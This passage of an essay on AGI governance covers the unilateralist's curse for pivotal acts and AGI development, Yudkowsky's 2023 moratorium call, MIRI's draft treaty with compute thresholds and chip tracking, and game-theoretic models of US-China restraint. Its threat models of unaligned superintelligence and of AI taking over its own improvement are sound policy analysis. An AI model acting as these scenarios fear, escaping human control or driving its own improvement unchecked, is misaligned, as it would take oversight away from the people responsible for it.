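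AGI developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and have heard the same arguments about pivotal acts. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyses how shared errors affect groups that accept or reject proposals, including groups in which one approval is enough. As the correlation between errors approaches 1, a group of fixed size behaves increasingly like a single member. Under the paper's formula, when V is −1, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead falls from 57.8% with independent errors to about 38% with a correlation of 0.6.

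Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make majority voting less reliable as a remedy. At the same correlation, even a majority vote among an unlimited number of actors would be wrong about 10% of the time. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truthfulness of answers. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. If AGI developers asked their AI systems whether a pivotal act was wise, several developers might well receive the same wrong answer.

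The model also assumes that everyone aims at the common good. Most people who defend pivotal acts probably do, which makes the curse more relevant to them than to a company seeking profit. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), notes that self-interest is another source of harm, because what benefits the actor may harm everyone else, and that if actors tend towards optimism, even a single actor is likely to go ahead with something harmful. A team that has spent years preparing a pivotal act may well have that tendency.

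The last assumption is that the initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. Critch denies this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, because he expects part of the harm to come from other laboratories' fear of the one that acts. Defenders of pivotal acts also have reason to reject the assumption, because they think the act is good only if the actor's AI is aligned, so a careful developer's act is worth more than a careless one's. If they are right, a rival's refusal is weaker evidence against acting, since the rival may have refused only because it distrusted its own AI.

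This is probably the best way for a defender to escape the curse, but it depends on the developer being right that it is more careful than the others. Several developers may believe that about themselves. The one that most overrates its own AI is the most likely to act, so the same bias affects this judgment too.

### Building AGI in the first place

The model applies more simply to the decision to build AGI. Several developers each judge whether their system is safe enough, and the most confident goes first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the curse this way in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, which may leave "the least cautious actor determining the outcome". They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed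 concerns about safety. Most of these could not have built AGI, so 72 is much too high a value for N, but ten capable developers would give the 82.2% chance in the example above. Fear of rivals makes matters worse than the model implies, because a developer that would otherwise have waited may go ahead despite its own doubts about safety.

Advocates of a pivotal act can cite the curse to argue that if the most confident developer will decide for everyone, somebody has to stop that developer first. But any sufficiently capable actor can also decide on its own to stop the developer by force. The actor that does so will probably be unusually pessimistic about everyone else's AGI and unusually confident in its own, and both estimates are likely to be exaggerated.

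### When one party can block an agreement

Bostrom and his co-authors extend the curse to cases in which any one party can spoil a joint initiative. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there. The paper's modern examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If V is +1, each party wrongly refuses 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one refuses is 29.2% when two parties must agree and 57.8% when five must.

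Applying these figures to an AGI treaty is an inference from the paper's model, since the paper does not discuss AGI. Suppose halting AGI would be good for the world and only the United States and China have to agree. Honest error alone would then prevent the treaty more than a quarter of the time, or more than half the time if five powers had to agree. A treaty that can take effect with fewer parties has a better chance, provided those left out cannot build AGI themselves. Under the principle of conformity, a government about to refuse alone should consider why all the others judged differently.

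A commenter on *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that governments would need to be much more convinced of the danger to make a pact with a rival than to restrain their own companies if there were no foreign competition. In the model, that means a higher threshold. If both governments require an estimate of at least 0.5 instead of 0, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses rises from 29.2% to 52.2%.

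Governments also refuse treaties because they expect to lose from them, and a better understanding of the curse would not change that. But a government that refuses this year can join next year, whereas nobody may be able to recall an unaligned AGI. The sooner one expects AGI, the less reassuring this is. Requiring unanimity also protects against harmful treaties. If the treaty had a V of −1, all five powers would approve it by mistake only about once in 10,000 times. This matters if the body that enforces the ban might become oppressive.

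### Have dissenters done more good than harm?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions have adapted to individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to later trials, which exist to catch such problems. Most entrepreneurs overestimate their ideas, but society gains from letting them try. Armstrong also thinks it unlikely that a single city would start geoengineering over the world's objections, although many cities could afford to.

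He makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, for badly regulated areas and for new technologies, and he thought future AI would fall into all three categories. Because there is little data on extreme risks, people have to rely on their own models and reach very different conclusions, which strengthens the curse. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 2 while V stays at −1, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. A pivotal act also lacks the later checks that make the malaria researcher's optimism harmless, because it would end other people's power to object.

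*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, goes further and argues that progress has often depended on people who defied majority opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Dissenters already face punishment, loss of funding and the human tendency to conform, so a principle of conformity would add another obstacle. Bostrom and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. In the 2013 version, they admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing for the argument. They reply that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped to offset this.

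They also suggest that humanity may just have been lucky. Many separate acts of defiance can amount to one large bet on science and innovation, and winning that bet once does not prove it was wise. This matters more when losing would mean extinction, because nobody would be left to record the loss.

Most of the famous dissenters are poor precedents for an irreversible act. Galileo and Semmelweis had to persuade people, who could examine their evidence and reject it. One commenter on the essay argues that the printing press was similar, because a text has no effect until readers accept it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whom the essay also cites, used his own judgment to avoid setting off something irreversible when he treated a 1983 warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Thomas Austin is a closer comparison for a pivotal act. He was a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits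 from England to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The essay makes an exception for weapons technology, on the grounds that people already understand its harms. A pivotal act would require something very like a weapon, but people disagree about the harms of both AGI and an attempt to stop it. Anyone considering a pivotal act therefore has more reason to discount their own judgment than the exception suggests.

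Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If AGI is going to kill everyone, waiting for agreement is not safe, and a good estimate of V already accounts for that. Someone with strong grounds for expecting extinction needs a smaller discount than the thresholds of 0.54 and 1 imply, because those thresholds assume that initiatives are as likely to be harmful as beneficial before anyone examines them. But other well-informed people who have considered much of the same evidence are far less certain of extinction, so an actor who expects it has to discount that expectation too.

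## Stopping AGI by international agreement

In *TIME* magazine on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky asked governments to stop AGI, which he was almost certain would cause human extinction. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He thought six months was far too short, because making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering it as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He asked them to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and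 nuclear powers to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

He was describing what he thought would be enough, not what he expected to happen, so the proposal is mostly consistent with his earlier remark that "Earth was never going to go down that route". He had, however, become slightly more hopeful about the public. He explained in the article that, according to friends, people outside the AI industry who first hear of the danger respond that maybe we should not build AGI. He had spent twenty years trying to persuade people inside the industry, and this response gave him "a tiny flash of hope". But he also wrote that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened.

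Lowering the ceiling over time would also address a point from his 2022 essay, that restraint only buys time unless hardware and software progress both stop. People could still invent better algorithms, but the limit on computing power would fall to compensate.

### Force against countries that refuse

The proposed airstrikes drew most of the criticism. One reader objected that Yudkowsky would attack any country with a large enough cluster, whether or not it had signed the treaty, and that this was not treaty enforcement. A defender compared the proposal to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that a country that stayed outside it and openly made biological weapons could also expect retaliation, possibly military.

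Legally, the objection is mostly right. A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authorisation of the Security Council, and building a data centre is not an armed attack. The Council could authorise a strike if all five permanent members supported the ban, and bombing a small country that defied it would then be a form of law enforcement. But a permanent member that refused the ban would veto the resolution, so a coalition that attacked it would be acting on its own judgment. The legal case for a strike is therefore weakest against the permanent members, which include some of the states most able to build AGI.

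A coalition is much less prone to the unilateralist's curse than a laboratory acting alone, provided that several governments must agree before any of them strikes. The most alarmed government then cannot decide for the rest. The coalition loses this advantage if each member may strike whenever its own intelligence service is worried enough.

Defenders expected governments to try diplomacy first and then sanctions, and thought most small countries would give in once the major powers had agreed. They also cited two Israeli air raids, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 raid.

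One critic wrote that risking nuclear war made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20 percent, as the critic believed most experts did. Another argued that people who know their estimate is an outlier should hesitate to take extreme action based on it, even after they have adjusted it for other experts' disagreement. This critic judged Yudkowsky less harshly than someone who acts alone, because Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which also hear from experts with more typical views.

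Whether a strike on a data centre would save lives on average depends on how likely it is to prevent extinction. Suppose a full nuclear war would kill half of humanity. Counting only people now alive, a strike saves lives on average if the chance that it starts such a war is less than twice the chance that it prevents extinction. A government that gave a strike a 10 percent chance of preventing extinction could therefore accept almost a 20 percent risk of war, and it wouldn't need to be 99 percent sure of extinction to accept some risk. But the chance that destroying one data centre prevents extinction is lower than the chance that AGI causes it, because most clusters would never produce a superintelligence and the owner of a ruined one can rebuild. If a strike had a 0.5 percent chance of preventing extinction, the risk of war would have to stay below 1 percent, and a strike on a nuclear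 power may not be that safe.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

In November 2025 MIRI published a detailed version of the halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. For readers who think the chance of extinction is only about 10 percent, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even this is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear plants. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

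They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition and to use access to AI infrastructure, promises of security and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in almost every other country. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. The council would start small so that the agreement could be amended quickly, with few signatures. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

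The main limits are on training. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The draft has three levels:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it. People could still use existing models.

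To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones.

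The 16-chip limit makes sense given what such a cluster can do. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, and developers typically get about half of that in practice. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could therefore break the monitoring rules by reaching 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and break the ban.

### Why the draft restricts research

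That protection would not last if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, developers could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP using only 10^24 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The ban's threshold would have to fall to that level just to hold ability constant, and the 16 unmonitored chips could do that training in under two months instead of four years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

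Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Inspectors might get no warning of a similar jump after the agreement took effect. A method unlike deep learning, the approach behind current AI, might need so little computing power that counting chips would be useless.

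The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify, but permits narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of illegal research.

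The coalition would first respond to countries that stay outside the agreement or openly break its rules by restricting exports of chips and the machines that make them. It would then use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and finally any other means its members had to disrupt those countries' AI projects. The paper compares this to past interventions against states that violated arms-control agreements. It describes the use of force less bluntly than Yudkowsky did, but a country that continued despite sanctions would face much the same threat.

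The halt might last decades. It could end once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems and broadly agreed on which methods work, and once governments had strong controls on misuse.

### Objections to the draft

Tracking researchers and centralising computing power would give governments tools they could abuse. Scher and colleagues admit this, but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is in tension with their belief that developers are not on track to align a superintelligence. If they are right about alignment, nobody would be in control, and the better defence of the surveillance is that extinction is worse. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared among several countries.

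Secret projects are a harder problem. The paper names hidden state programmes inside the coalition as one of the two main threats, along with countries outside it, and concedes that it cannot predict how well inspections would work. The draft agreement does not require existing chips to be destroyed, so a country that left might be able to build a superintelligence before anyone could intervene. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to a decade or more. The paper proposes the weaker version because it lets people keep using existing AI, which makes it easier to accept.

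Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI could do the alignment research. MIRI replies that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones would be dangerous to build. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has a different objection, which also applies to Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. MIRI would answer that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting for a more instructive model means accepting the risk that it will be fatal.

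AI progress in 2026 has weakened the draft. The draft warned that if AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. A government could still ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but existing models trained with more than that could keep looking for better algorithms. If they made training ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times, then after three years 10^21 FLOP would achieve what 10^24 does now. That is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring, and 16 chips could perform that much computation in about a day and a half. An agreement written now would need a lower threshold and rules on using AI for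 AI research.

### Would restraint be rational?

One answer to the lack of political will is that leaders who understood the danger would act. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (November 2026) argued that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But in a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modeled the same contest as a single round and found that both countries' economies grow most if they cooperate, but that they end up sabotaging each other.

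The answer depends on the payoffs. As an illustration, give each country 0 if both hold back, 20 if it alone gets a safe superintelligence, −20 if its rival does, and −100 if everyone dies. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Suppose also that the chance of extinction is the same whether one country races or both do. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Chance that a race ends in extinction | It races, rival holds back | Both race | It holds back, rival races |
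|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | −10 | −28 |
| 20% | −4 | −20 | −36 |
| 30% | −16 | −30 | −44 |

At 10 percent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without penalties the countries would break a promise to hold back. Above about 17 percent, a country that is sure its rival will hold back should hold back too, because winning is no longer worth the risk. But if it expects its rival to race, it should still race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

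With these numbers, a 10 percent risk would move a government only if it valued victory at less than about a ninth of what it would lose by extinction, though MIRI thinks that risk should be enough. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even at very high risk, since everyone shares the danger but only the winner gets the prize. In this model, a state that expects its rival to race does race at such risk, but one that trusts its rival to stop will also stop once the risk is above 17 percent.

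The level of trust needed can also be calculated. At a risk of 30 percent, holding back is the better choice for a country that is at least 47 percent confident that its rival will do the same. At 20 percent, it has to be 80 percent confident. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this problem the assurance dilemma. It is the best argument for MIRI's expensive inspections, which would do more than any speech about shared danger to make restraint rational.

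Changing the assumptions can make restraint more or less attractive. If a second racer makes disaster much more likely, for example by forcing both countries to skip safety work, a country may do better to hold back even when its rival races. If one racer creates a 30 percent risk of disaster, this happens when two create a risk above 44 percent. That would be the best case for Martin and Kelly's conclusion. But an agreement may also leave the United States permanently ahead, which Salib doubts China would accept. If being permanently second is worth −10 to China instead of 0, China would keep to the agreement at a 30 percent risk but break it at 20 percent. Leaders will also act on their own estimates of the risk, and Trump's and Xi's may be very different.

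### What companies and governments had agreed by late 2026

Amodei published the essay quoted above on 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development. Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step.

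Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, a danger close to one that MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China, so the deal he has in mind might leave China behind.

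Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from Trump hindered a joint slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to industry self-regulation and noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. The proposal may still be sincere, but a leader has less to lose than its rivals from a rule that slows everyone.

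At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

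Governments made stronger statements at the United Nations the week before. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt work on self-improving AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts that in September 2025 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight.

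Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline can help after an accident but does not show either country what the other is doing in its data centres.
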